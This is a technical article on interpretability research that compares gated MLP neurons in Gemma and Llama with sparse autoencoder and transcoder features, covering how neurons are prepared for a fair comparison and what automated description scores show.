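# MLP neurons compared with sparse autoencoder and transcoder features in Gemma and Llama

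## What are the units being compared?

Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama are families of openly released language models. Both are transformers, which are stacks of blocks that each contain an attention layer and an MLP layer. Every token of text has a running vector, called the residual stream, and each layer adds to it in turn. The attention layer moves information between token positions. The MLP layer (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) processes each position separately. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain such a network through parts small enough for a person to understand. In an MLP layer, the obvious candidates are the hidden units, called neurons.

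Researchers mostly stopped using neurons as the unit of analysis because many looked polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responded to several unrelated concepts. They turned to features, which are the units of a second, much sparser network trained to reproduce the model's activations. Most early evidence for the switch came from small models whose MLP layers have no gate. Gemma and Llama have gated MLPs, in which a neuron is a different kind of unit, so it is an open question whether learned features still outperform neurons in these models and by how much.

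According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026), automated scoring did much to settle the comparison in favour of features. In this test, a language model writes a description of a unit, and a model then uses the description to predict where the unit fires. Learned features scored higher than neurons.

### The gated MLP and its neurons

In GPT-2, each hidden unit of an MLP layer takes one weighted sum of the incoming vector and passes it through a nonlinear function, GELU. In the gated MLPs of Gemma and Llama, each hidden unit takes two weighted sums, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the results. In *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, Shazeer (2020) tested several gated layers in T5, an encoder-decoder model from Google. Held-out log-perplexity, where lower is better, fell from 1.677 with plain ReLU units to 1.633 with GEGLU,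 which Gemma uses, and 1.636 with SwiGLU, which Llama uses. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain.

The whole layer fits in one line:

MLP(x) = W_down(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here x is the vector that enters the layer and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In Llama the nonlinearity σ is SiLU, which multiplies its input z by the logistic sigmoid of z. In Gemma it is GELU, which multiplies z by Φ(z), the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Neuron i has its own row in W_gate, its own row in W_up and its own column in W_down. Write g_i for the product of x with the gate row and u_i for its product with the up row. The neuron is then

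a_i = σ(g_i) u_i

that is, the value after gating and before the down projection. (Names vary. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, put the letter G on the projection that skips the nonlinearity, but the product is the same.)

For example, if a SiLU-gated neuron has g = 3 and u = 2, SiLU(g) is about 2.86 and the neuron's value is about 5.7. With the same gate and u = −2, the value is about −5.7. With g = −3 and u = 2, SiLU(g) is about −0.14 and the value is about −0.3. SiLU never falls below about −0.28, so a neuron whose gate is negative stays near zero unless u is very large in magnitude.

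A gated neuron can have large positive or large negative activations, whereas a GPT-2 neuron's activation is either near zero or positive, because GELU never falls below about −0.17. Shabalin and Piotrowski plotted one neuron's activations in Gemma 3 4B and found a sharp peak at zero with heavy tails on both sides. The large values occurred when the gate was open, and the two signs of u were about equally common. The sign has no meaning of its own, because reversing the signs of both a neuron's up row and its down column flips the sign of its activations without changing the layer's output. Ranking texts by their largest positive activation works for GPT-2 but misses a gated neuron's large negative activations, so recent comparisons count each sign as a separate unit.

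Two vectors in this layer are easy to confuse. The MLP activations are the list of all the a_i. The MLP output is what the layer adds to the residual stream:

MLP(x) = a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + … + a_n d_n

where d_i is neuron i's column of W_down. In Gemma 2 2B the activations have 9,216 entries and the output has 2,304. An entry of the output mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer, so it is not a neuron, and the public sparse autoencoders for MLP layers work on the output.

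Gating also reduces the number of neurons that fit in a given parameter count, because a gated layer has three weight matrices where GPT-2's has two. Shazeer kept the parameter count constant by cutting the hidden units by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048. Gemma and Llama made smaller cuts or none. Gemma 2 2B has four neurons per residual dimension, the traditional ratio for ungated layers, and Llama 3.1 8B has 3.5.

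### Superposition and the privileged basis

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) breaks this hypothesis into four properties: an activation vector is a combination of independent features; each feature is a direction, and the length along that direction gives the feature's strength; only a few features are active at a time; and there are more features than dimensions.

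Suppose a layer of two neurons represents three concepts as directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). When only the second concept is present, a readout for the first gives −0.5, and a threshold at zero removes this false signal. However, the first neuron's activation now changes for all three concepts. Concepts that occur together also weaken each other's readings, so the scheme works well only when concepts are rare. Someone examining the neurons one by one would find them hard to interpret, even though each concept has its own direction in the layer.

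The architecture also gives a reason to expect some order in the neurons. A basis is a set of axes for describing a vector, and the residual stream has no special basis. If every vector in it were rotated, and the surrounding weights rotated to match, the model would compute the same thing, apart from the scaling in the normalisation layers. Rotating the hidden coordinates inside an MLP does change the result, because the nonlinearity acts on each coordinate separately. Interpretability researchers therefore call the neuron axes a privileged basis. In a gated MLP, the entry-by-entry product also ties the computation to those axes.

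A privileged basis makes concepts more likely to line up with neurons but does not guarantee it, as the example with three concepts shows. He et al. treat misalignment as the normal case. The extent of misalignment in Gemma and Llama has to be measured, and it could easily differ between layers of the same model.

### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

If concepts are directions that do not match the neurons, one can try to learn the directions from data. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network with a single hidden layer that learns to rebuild an activation vector x from a few active features:

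f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Each row of the encoder W_enc determines when one feature fires, and the matching column of the decoder W_dec is that feature's direction. Here σ is the SAE's activation function, which is separate from the model's gate. Training minimises the squared error ‖x − x̂‖², with a penalty or a hard limit on the number of active features. The full set of features is called a dictionary.

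A transcoder has the same form and a different target. Its input x is the vector that enters the MLP layer, and it learns to predict what the layer puts out:

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec, with training to minimise ‖MLP(x) − ŷ‖²

An SAE of the MLP output describes the result of the layer's computation, whereas a transcoder replaces the computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) uses transcoders to trace circuits, the small subgraphs of a model that produce a particular behaviour. SAE features tend to be dense combinations of many neurons, so following one through an MLP layer requires tracking many nonlinearities. The direct contribution of an earlier transcoder feature to a later one at the same token is the earlier feature's activation times the dot product of its decoder direction with the later feature's encoder direction. The dot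 product depends only on weights, so it is the same for every input.

Their evidence came from GPT-2 small, Pythia-410M and Pythia-1.4B, which all have ungated MLPs. In a blind test on one layer of Pythia-410M, they judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, compared with 38 of 50 features from an SAE trained on the MLP input. The test did not include neurons, and Ye and colleagues criticize the work for leaving open how interpretable the layer's own hidden units were.

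An MLP layer's output is a sum of fixed directions d_i, each multiplied by a weight a_i that depends on the input. A transcoder's output has the same form, plus a constant. The two differ in the encoder (each transcoder feature has one linear readout, while a gated neuron has two), the sign of the activations (a feature's is never negative), the number of units and the sparsity. Ye and colleagues conclude that neurons can go through the same tests as SAE features, with a_i as the activation and d_i as the feature direction.

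Two variants of the transcoder recur in work on Gemma and Llama. A skip transcoder adds a linear path from input to output:

ŷ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec + W_skip x

The extra matrix handles the linear part of the MLP's behaviour, so the features don't have to. In a cross-layer transcoder, which covers many layers at once, each feature takes its input at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. This suits concepts that the model builds up over several layers. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) notes that cross-layer transcoders are computationally demanding because the number of decoder weights grows with the square of the number of layers.

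Dictionaries also differ in how they keep most features at zero. Suppose four features have the values 0.2, 1.5, −0.7 and 0.9 before the activation function. ReLU zeroes only the negative value. It gives little sparsity on its own, so training adds a penalty on the total activation. TopK keeps the k largest values, so with k = 1 only 1.5 remains. JumpReLU zeroes every value below a threshold learned separately for each feature. If every threshold were 0.5, it would keep 1.5 and 0.9 unchanged. The number of active features can vary between tokens with JumpReLU but is fixed with TopK. Llama Scope combines the two methods by training with TopK and then switching to a fixed threshold that leaves k features active on average.

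The number of features in a dictionary is its width, and the average number active per token is its L0. Both affect any comparison. For example, reconstruction is easier with 150 active features than with 10. SiLU and GELU almost never return exactly zero, so a layer of 9,216 neurons has a raw L0 of about 9,216 even when most of the values are negligible. A fair comparison with dictionary features therefore requires a cut-off for counting a neuron as active.

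The common measure of reconstruction accuracy is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the squared error of the reconstruction divided by the squared error from always predicting the average vector. Different releases do not always define FVU the same way. Llama Scope divides by the squared length of the original vector, without subtracting an average, which makes the same reconstruction look better whenever the average is far from zero.

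### The public dictionaries for Gemma and Llama

Neurons are part of the model, but dictionaries must be trained separately, and few academic groups have the resources to do this for every layer of a modern model. The comparisons therefore rely on a few public releases. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes Google DeepMind's first suite, which took more than a fifth of the compute used to train GPT-3.

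The table lists the main dictionaries for MLP layers and the number of neurons in the layer each one describes. Widths are per layer.

| Dictionary | Model | Site | Layers | Width | Neurons per layer | Width ÷ neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope SAEs | Gemma 2 2B | MLP output | all 26 | 16,384 and 65,536 | 9,216 | 1.8 and 7.1 |
| Gemma Scope transcoders | Gemma 2 2B | MLP input to output | all 26 | 16,384 | 9,216 | 1.8 |
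| Gemma Scope 2 SAEs | Gemma 3 4B | MLP output | all 34 | 16,384 and 262,144 | 10,240 | 1.6 and 25.6 |
| Gemma Scope 2 transcoders, with and without skip | Gemma 3 4B | MLP input to output | all 34 | 16,384 and 262,144 | 10,240 | 1.6 and 25.6 |
| Llama Scope SAEs | Llama 3.1 8B | MLP output | all 32 | 32,768 and 131,072 | 14,336 | 2.3 and 9.1 |
| Llama Scope transcoders | Llama 3.1 8B | MLP input to output | all 32 | 32,768 and 131,072 | 14,336 | 2.3 and 9.1 |
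| Skip transcoders | Llama 3.2 1B | MLP input to output | all 16 | 131,072 | 8,192 | 16 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | Llama 3.2 1B | MLP inputs to outputs of the same and later layers | all 16 | 32,768 | 8,192 | 4 |

Gemma Scope also covers the 42 layers of Gemma 2 9B, with SAEs of 16,384 and 131,072 features but no transcoders. Gemma Scope 2 covers five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. McDougall and colleagues trained a wider range of widths and sparsities for four layers of each model. In the 4B model these are layers 9, 17, 22 and 29, counting from zero, and later work often uses layer 22. They trained cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models. Both Gemma suites and Llama Scope also include SAEs for attention outputs and the residual stream, but those describe more than the MLP layer and have no directly corresponding neurons.

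Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose trained and published skip transcoders for Llama 3.2 1B in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025). Each has 131,072 features, 32 of which are active per token. They trained the same design on Gemma 2 2B. Shabalin and Piotrowski used public skip transcoders of this width, as well as cross-layer transcoders, for both models.

The choice of SAE or transcoder release can affect how neurons compare. On Gemma 2 2B, Lieberum and colleagues found that replacing an MLP layer with a transcoder damaged the model's predictions more than inserting an SAE of the MLP output with the same L0. Dunefsky and colleagues had found the reverse on GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues listed the gated MLP, differences in training and implementation errors as possible causes. Paulo and colleagues later found that skip transcoders did less damage than SAEs on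 Gemma 2 2B, raising the prediction loss by 0.53 per cent compared with 1.60 per cent. Their study and Lieberum's differed in activation function and width as well as in the skip connection, so the cause remains uncertain, but gating alone evidently does not rule out a good transcoder. If a neuron matches a Gemma Scope transcoder on Gemma 2 2B, the reason may be that the transcoder is weak. Ye and colleagues used the Gemma Scope transcoders for Gemma 2 2B. For Llama 3.1 8B they report only SAEs, although Llama Scope also includes transcoders.

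Unlike Llama, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 apply a normalisation step after the MLP. The Gemma Scope dictionaries target the output after that step, but a neuron's down column describes its contribution before it. Comparing a feature's direction with a neuron's therefore requires undoing the scaling first, as Shabalin and Piotrowski do for Gemma 3.

The dictionaries in He et al. are described as 8 and 32 times the size of the residual stream, but the narrower one has only 2.3 features per neuron in the layer. A dictionary of fixed width has fewer features per neuron in a larger model. For example, 262,144 features amount to 38 per neuron in Gemma 3 1B, which has 6,912 neurons per layer, and 12 per neuron in the 27B model, which has 21,504. If each neuron counts as two units, one for each sign, the neurons can even outnumber the features. A layer of Gemma 2 2B then has 18,432 units, while the Gemma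 Scope transcoder that replaces it has 16,384 features.

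## How should neurons be prepared for a fair comparison?

Studies that compare learned features with "neurons" have measured different things. Some use the coordinates of the MLP output, and others use the MLP activations. Some include every neuron at every token, while others keep only the strongest few. They also differ in whether they count a neuron's positive and negative activations as one unit or two, and in whether they weight an activation by the length of the vector the neuron writes. Each of these choices can change the neurons' scores even when the model stays the same.

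Most of the evidence on Gemma and Llama comes from Ye and colleagues, Shabalin and Piotrowski, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which traces circuits through individual neurons. Their baselines look like this:

| Study | Vector | Units kept | Sign | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | MLP activations | all, or the 10 largest per token in absolute value | one unit per neuron, active only when positive | raw and norm-weighted |
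| Arora and colleagues | MLP outputs and MLP activations | those with the largest estimated effect on the model's answer | labelled by sign in case studies | part of the effect estimate |
| Shabalin and Piotrowski | MLP activations | the 32, 64 or 128 largest per token in absolute value | two units per neuron | raw |

### MLP outputs or MLP activations

Using the MLP output as the baseline compares the same vector in two forms, its own coordinates and SAE features. But the output coordinates are not neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons that write the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). If only the first neuron fires, with a value of 5, the output is (3, 4). One active neuron has produced two active coordinates, and the other neuron also writes to both when it fires.

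Using MLP outputs as the neuron baseline puts neurons at a severe disadvantage. Arora and colleagues found that earlier circuit studies had done this, and that switching to MLP activations made circuits about 100 times smaller. They hypothesize that this is because MLP activations have a privileged basis and MLP outputs do not. Consistent with this, their estimates of how much each unit contributed to the model's choice of verb had a wider spread and more outliers for MLP activations than for the other vectors they tested. A circuit can be small when a few units have large effects, rather than many units having similar ones.

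A result about MLP output coordinates is therefore weak evidence about neurons. It measures how much an SAE improves on axes that nobody had much reason to expect to be interpretable.

### Signed or sign-split neurons

Ye and colleagues count a gated neuron as active only when its value is above zero. But their top-k version selects the ten neurons with the largest absolute values at each token, so a strongly negative neuron can take one of the ten places even though they don't add the token to the list of texts where that neuron is active. If positive and negative values are equally common among the selected neurons, only about half of the places add to any neuron's list.

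Pooling both signs in one unit would create a different problem. If the positive activations occur on one kind of text and the negative ones on another, the pooled unit looks polysemantic even when each side is consistent. Splitting the neuron avoids both problems:

p_i = max(a_i, 0), which writes d_i

n_i = max(−a_i, 0), which writes −d_i

a_i d_i = p_i d_i + n_i (−d_i)

The last line is exact, so splitting leaves the layer's output unchanged. At most one of p_i and n_i is above zero at any token, so keeping the k largest split units is the same as keeping the k neurons with the largest absolute values.

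A neuron's negative side matters too. Arora and colleagues traced how Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and picked out 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions. Thirteen of them carry a negative label, including the neuron with the largest effect in the group that promotes saying a capital. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire also counts each sign separately and calls them "neuron poles", in work on Qwen3-32B that thezvi quotes in *I Can See Everything*.

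Splitting gives neurons an advantage in tests that search for the best unit, because it doubles the number of candidates. The advantage seems fair, since the two halves exist in the model without extra training, and a wide dictionary for Gemma 3 4B still has about 13 times as many candidates as the split neurons. The halves are also more constrained than two features, because they must write exactly opposite vectors.

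### The effective encoder

To compare a neuron's two input rows with a transcoder feature's one encoder direction, Shabalin and Piotrowski approximate each strongly active sign-split neuron by a single direction, its effective encoder. The derivation starts with the gradient of a_i, which is the direction in which a small change to the layer's input x raises a_i fastest. Write w_gate and w_up for the neuron's two rows. Since a_i = σ(g_i) u_i, the product rule gives

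∇a_i = σ′(g_i) u_i w_gate + σ(g_i) w_up

When g_i is large, SiLU and GELU both return almost exactly their input, so σ(g_i) ≈ g_i and σ′(g_i) ≈ 1. The gradient becomes

∇a_i ≈ u_i w_gate + g_i w_up

If u_i is positive and about as large as g_i, the gradient weights the two rows about equally and points near w_up + w_gate. If u_i is negative and of similar size, the gradient points near w_up − w_gate. Moving along this direction makes a_i less negative, so the unit n_i, which measures the strength of the negative activation, responds to the reverse, w_gate − w_up. This fits because a strong negative activation requires a large positive product with the gate row and a large negative product with the up row.

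A SiLU neuron with g = 3 and u = 2 has σ′(3) ≈ 1.09 and σ(3) ≈ 2.86, so its gradient is about 2.18 w_gate + 2.86 w_up. If w_gate and w_up are orthogonal and have length 1, the gradient has length 3.59 and its dot product with w_up + w_gate is 5.03. The cosine similarity is then 5.03 / (3.59 × √2), or about 0.99. The large-gate approximation uses weights of 2 and 3 instead, which gives a cosine of 0.98. The table repeats the exact calculation for other values.

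| g | u | Activation | Weight on gate row | Weight on up row | Cosine with w_up ± w_gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 5.7 | 2.18 | 2.86 | 0.99 |
| 3 | −2 | −5.7 | −2.18 | 2.86 | 0.99 |
| 6 | 1 | 6.0 | 1.01 | 5.99 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.20 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The last two rows show where the approximation fails. With g = 0.2, the gate is barely open and the neuron responds almost entirely to the gate row. This case matters little because the activation is small and top-k thresholding would normally remove it. With g = 6 and u = 1, the activation is as large as in the first row, but the gradient lies mostly along the up row. The effective encoder can therefore be inaccurate for a token even when the activation is large.

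Balanced cases, where g and u are about equal, may be more common. If the rows are orthogonal and have length 1, an activation near 6 needs g² + u² to be about 12 when the two values are equal, but 37 when they are 6 and 1. The smaller sum is more likely if the inputs vary about equally in all directions. Shabalin and Piotrowski checked 300 neurons from layers 15, 20 and 22 of Gemma 3 4B and found that the average direction at high activations roughly matched the prediction. Individual tokens could still scatter widely around that average, so the effective encoder summarizes a neuron better than it describes each activation.

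The formula is also safest when the two rows have similar lengths. Doubling a neuron's up row and halving its down column changes neither the layer's output nor the gradient's direction, but it turns w_up + w_gate towards the up row. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that a neuron's two effective encoders, w_up + w_gate and w_up − w_gate, are nearly orthogonal, and attribute this to the gate and up rows being nearly orthogonal. However, the encoders' dot product is ‖w_up‖² − ‖w_gate‖², which is zero only if the rows have equal length. When the encoders are orthogonal, the positive and negative sides of a neuron respond to unrelated directions, which is another reason to count them separately.

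### All neurons or the top k

With SiLU, a_i is above zero whenever g_i and u_i have the same sign, even if both are negative. For example, g = −3 and u = −2 give a value of about 0.3. If the signs are independent and balanced, an untreated neuron counts as active on half of all tokens, mostly with tiny values. In the Gemma Scope transcoder that Ye and colleagues used for layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, 89 of 16,384 features are active on an average token, so each feature fires on about 0.5 per cent of tokens on average. Predicting where a unit fires from a written description is therefore a very different task for untreated neurons than for transcoder features.

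Ye and colleagues make neurons sparse by keeping only the k largest at each token. In the notation used here, their top-k variant is

MLP_k(x) = W_down Top_k(σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where Top_k leaves the k entries with the largest absolute values unchanged and sets the others to zero. Whether this helps neurons depends on the test. It removes the weak activations that are hardest to describe, but it also removes information that a classifier could use and part of the layer's output. On their benchmark, top-k neurons scored higher than untreated ones for automated descriptions and lower for concept detection and reconstruction.

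The value of k has to be close to the number of dictionary features active per token. Ye and colleagues used k = 10 in their main experiments, so in layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B they compared ten neurons per token with 89 transcoder features. This puts neurons at a substantial disadvantage in any test of how much of the layer's output is preserved. In one experiment, Shabalin and Piotrowski matched the two more closely by setting k at each token to the number of transcoder features active there.

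A fixed activation cut-off in place of top-k would not suit all layers. The norm of the residual stream grows as each layer adds to it, so a late MLP layer must write a larger vector to have the same relative effect. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that in Qwen 3 the smallest activation kept by top-k was about ten times higher in late layers than in early ones. A fixed cut-off that kept a reasonable number of neurons in early layers would therefore keep far too many in late ones. They attribute the growth to the lack of a normalisation step after the MLP. Llama also lacks this step, so it probably has the same problem, but they plotted the thresholds only for Qwen and Gemma.

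Top-k adapts to the scale of each layer and selects units the same way a TopK transcoder does. However, it keeps exactly k neurons at every token, no matter how many are strongly active. A separate threshold for each layer would also adapt to scale, and it would let the number of neurons vary, as JumpReLU does for dictionaries.

Top-k also assumes that a neuron's activation reflects its importance, but a neuron can fire strongly without affecting a particular prediction. Arora and colleagues point out that Anthropic's 2025 study of cross-layer transcoders tested neurons only after thresholding them by activation. The study did not report the more direct comparison of running the same gradient-based tracing method on neurons instead of transcoder features.

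For future comparisons, Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend top-k thresholding with k around 64 and treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. They also advise against using transcoders with an expansion factor below 4. They seem to mean features per neuron, because they say this rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models, which have very many neurons. The Gemma Scope transcoder for Gemma 2 2B has only 1.8 features per neuron, so by that standard it is too narrow to represent transcoders at their best.

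### Raw or norm-weighted activations

A neuron with activation a_i and down column d_i adds a_i d_i to the layer's output, so the size of its contribution depends on the length of d_i as well as on a_i. SAE features usually have decoder directions of length 1, so their activations can be compared directly. For example, a neuron with an activation of 4 and a down column of length 0.5 makes a contribution of size 2, while one with an activation of 3 and a column of length 1 makes a contribution of size 3. Top-k selection on raw activations would rank the first neuron higher, even though it contributes less.

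The correction in Ye and colleagues moves the length of the column into the activation. Let s_i = ‖d_i‖, let s be the list of these lengths, and let W̃_down be W_down with every column scaled to length 1. Their normalised top-k variant is

MLP_k,norm(x) = W̃_down Top_k((σ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x) ⊙ s)

With no top-k step, this returns exactly the original output. With top-k, it keeps the neurons that contribute the longest vectors.

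The correction is well motivated in theory. As with the effective encoder, doubling an up row and halving the matching down column leaves the model's behaviour unchanged but doubles the neuron's raw activation. The product s_i a_i stays the same, so the weighting should help neurons in tests that rank them against one another. It makes no difference in tests of a single neuron, because multiplying all of a neuron's activations by the same number preserves their order.

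Ye and colleagues found that normalisation had little effect on their scores, but their experiment does not settle whether it matters. According to their description, the code selected the top k neurons by raw activation and applied the lengths only when it computed the output, so both versions kept the same neurons and reconstructed the same vector. The formula above applies the weighting before the selection and could still produce different results.

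Circuit tracing results mostly don't depend on the scale or sign chosen for each neuron. Arora and colleagues score a neuron by multiplying its activation, or the change in its activation between two inputs, by the gradient of the model's answer with respect to that activation. Doubling a neuron's scale doubles the first factor and halves the second, and flipping its sign flips the sign of both, so the score stays the same.

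### The normalisation after Gemma's MLP

The Gemma dictionaries describe the MLP's result after a normalisation step, whereas the down columns describe it before that step. If z is the sum of all the a_i d_i, the step in Gemma 3 turns it into

y = (1 + w) ⊙ z / rms(z)

where rms(z) is the root mean square of the entries of z, and w is a learned vector that rescales each coordinate.

The rescaling can make unrelated directions look alike. For example, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but if the normalisation multiplies the first coordinate by 10, they become (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.98. Shabalin and Piotrowski therefore divide each transcoder decoder direction by 1 + w, entry by entry, before comparing it with a neuron. Without this correction, a few neurons or features that line up with the normalisation weights would dominate their comparison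 in many layers.

Dividing by rms(z) creates a separate problem for top-k. Removing most of the neurons usually shortens z, but the normalisation scales the result back to full length, which also magnifies any error in its direction. If we ignore w and the average output, the pruned and original vectors have equal lengths after normalisation, so the squared error relative to the original is 2(1 − c), where c is their cosine similarity. This exceeds 1 whenever c is below 0.5, which makes the pruned layer worse than predicting zero. Shabalin and Piotrowski found an FVU above 1 for untrained top-k neurons in Gemma 3 4B, and they consider the normalisation the likely cause. A small trained linear map on the pruned output corrects the scale. Without such a map, a poor reconstruction score on Gemma partly reflects the mismatch in scale.

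### What top-k leaves out

Top-k discards small activations, but thousands of them together can contribute substantially to a layer's output. Suppose that in a layer of 10,240 neurons, 64 contribute vectors of length 2 and the other 10,176 contribute vectors of length 0.1, all in random directions. The squared lengths then approximately add, so the strong neurons sum to a vector of length about 16 and the weak ones to a vector of length about 10. Top-k with k = 64 would discard roughly 28 per cent of the squared length of the output. The loss would be greater if the weak contributions tended to point the same way.

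Earlier work at Anthropic gives a reason to take this possibility seriously. Researchers there designed an activation function, SoLU, to discourage superposition and make neurons easier to interpret, but the model performed worse until they added an extra normalisation step. According to the LessWrong post *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, they came to suspect that this step helped partly by letting superposition back in through the smaller activations. Neurons could then seem easy to interpret at their highest activations while the model used their lower ones for something else. Cammarata's more recent and more optimistic account of neurons also allows for some use of low-level activations.

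Shabalin and Piotrowski studied only strong activations at single tokens. Based on informal investigation, they believe weak activations and patterns spread over several tokens can be at least as interpretable as strong ones. Neither top-k neurons nor the standard tests for dictionary features would detect such a pattern.

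## Are neurons harder to describe in words than learned features?

If a unit represents one concept, a short description of that concept should predict where the unit fires. Automated interpretability tests this on thousands of units, using language models instead of human readers. The method dates from 2023, when OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented GPT-4's descriptions and scores for every neuron in GPT-2. The method also supplied the main evidence that features are easier to describe than neurons in Gemma and Llama.

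### How a description gets a score

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version of the method and applied it to Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Their pipeline has three steps:

1. Run the model over 10 million tokens of web text and record where each unit fires.
2. Show another language model, the explainer, about 40 snippets of 32 tokens in which the unit fires, with the active tokens marked and their activations listed. The explainer writes a short description of what the snippets have in common.
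3. Give the description and some new snippets to a scorer model, and measure how well it can tell where the unit fires.

In simulation, OpenAI's original scoring method, the scorer predicts an activation for every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true activations. This is slow, so Paulo, Mallen and colleagues introduced faster alternatives and used two of them, detection and fuzzing, to compare neurons with features.

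In detection, the scorer reads the description and five snippets, and decides whether the unit fires anywhere in each one. In fuzzing, each snippet has some tokens marked, and the scorer decides whether the unit fires on those tokens. If the description is "American football positions, especially tight end", the scorer in detection should accept a snippet about a tight end and reject one about the names of months in Tolkien. In fuzzing, it should accept a snippet with the words "tight end" marked and reject one about line coaches with only the word "about" marked.

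A description's fuzzing and detection scores can differ sharply. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B fires on linking verbs such as "is". Its description scored 0.90 on fuzzing, because the scorer could recognise the right kind of word when it was marked, but only 0.43 on detection, because almost any passage contains a verb that might fit.

Both scores are accuracies, so guessing gives about 0.5. In their main tests, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues scored each unit on 100 snippets where it fires, ten from each tenth of its activation range, and 100 where it doesn't. If a neuron has five unrelated, equally common meanings and the description captures only one of them perfectly, the scorer recognises 20 of the 100 active snippets and correctly rejects all 100 inactive ones, for an accuracy of 0.60. A score just above chance therefore doesn't show whether a neuron has several clear meanings or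 none.

### The gap in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues made neurons sparse by keeping only the 32 or 256 most active ones at each token. The table gives the median scores.

| Model | Units | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | SAE with 131,072 features | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma 2 9B | SAE with 16,384 features | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma 2 9B | top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
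| Gemma 2 9B | top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | residual-stream SAE with 262,144 features | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MLP-output SAE with 262,144 features | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Control | SAE with random weights | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Control | random descriptions | 0.51 | 0.51 |

Llama's neurons and the SAE on its MLP output are the pair most closely matched by location in the model. The SAE's features score 24 points higher than the top 32 neurons on fuzzing and 26 points higher on detection. Llama's neurons score no better than the features of an untrained SAE. By the arithmetic above, a detection score of 0.53 would mean that the description covers only about 6 per cent of the text on which a typical neuron fires.

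In Gemma, the gap between neurons and SAE features is 11 to 15 points, but their score distributions overlap. A quarter of the top-32 neurons scored 0.70 or more on fuzzing, while a quarter of the features in the smaller SAE scored 0.63 or less. The Gemma SAEs in this comparison appear to be residual-stream SAEs, which describe more than the MLP layer. In Llama, residual-stream features scored two to four points higher than MLP-output features, so comparing neurons and features at the same site in Gemma might show a slightly smaller gap.

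The type of SAE probably matters little. Lieberum and colleagues report that JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs (which use a separate gate to decide which features fire) did about equally well with human raters and in simulation scoring on Gemma 2 9B.

How the neurons were prepared probably matters more. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues do not mention separating positive from negative activations, and pooling the two can make a consistent neuron look polysemantic.

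They also drew snippets from the whole range of activations for the explainer as well as the scorer. The median fuzzing score for SAE features was 0.77 with snippets from every tenth of the range, compared with 0.73 with only the strongest snippets. But the effect on individual features varied widely. One feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 9B fires most strongly on buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. With weaker examples included, the explanation also covered "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For a feature in layer 32, the score fell from 0.89 to 0.54 as the explanation changed from a description about food and leftovers to a vague remark about prepositions and articles.

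A neuron with one clear meaning at high activations and a mix of meanings at lower ones would behave like the food feature. Its low score would be accurate for the whole range but wouldn't show that its high activations have a clear meaning.

Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose later used the same pipeline to compare SAEs with skip transcoders. Fuzzing scores rose from 77.2 per cent for SAEs to 85.7 for skip transcoders in Llama 3.2 1B, and from 80.5 to 84.6 in Gemma 2 2B. Detection scores rose by 7.7 and 3.8 points respectively. They did not score any neurons and cited the 2024 result instead. Because skip transcoders scored higher than SAEs, neurons would probably trail them by more than they trailed SAEs. The size of that gap is unknown because the two studies used different models and different text.

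### Where neurons are polysemantic

Shabalin and Piotrowski studied how the clarity of neurons and Gemma Scope 2 transcoder features depends on activation strength in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They used a sort eval, a test that needs no written description. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, reads ten excerpts on which unit A fires and ten on which unit B fires, then decides which unit one more excerpt came from. Each excerpt has up to 40 tokens around the point where the unit fires most strongly. They ran 500 trials for each configuration and treated a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units.

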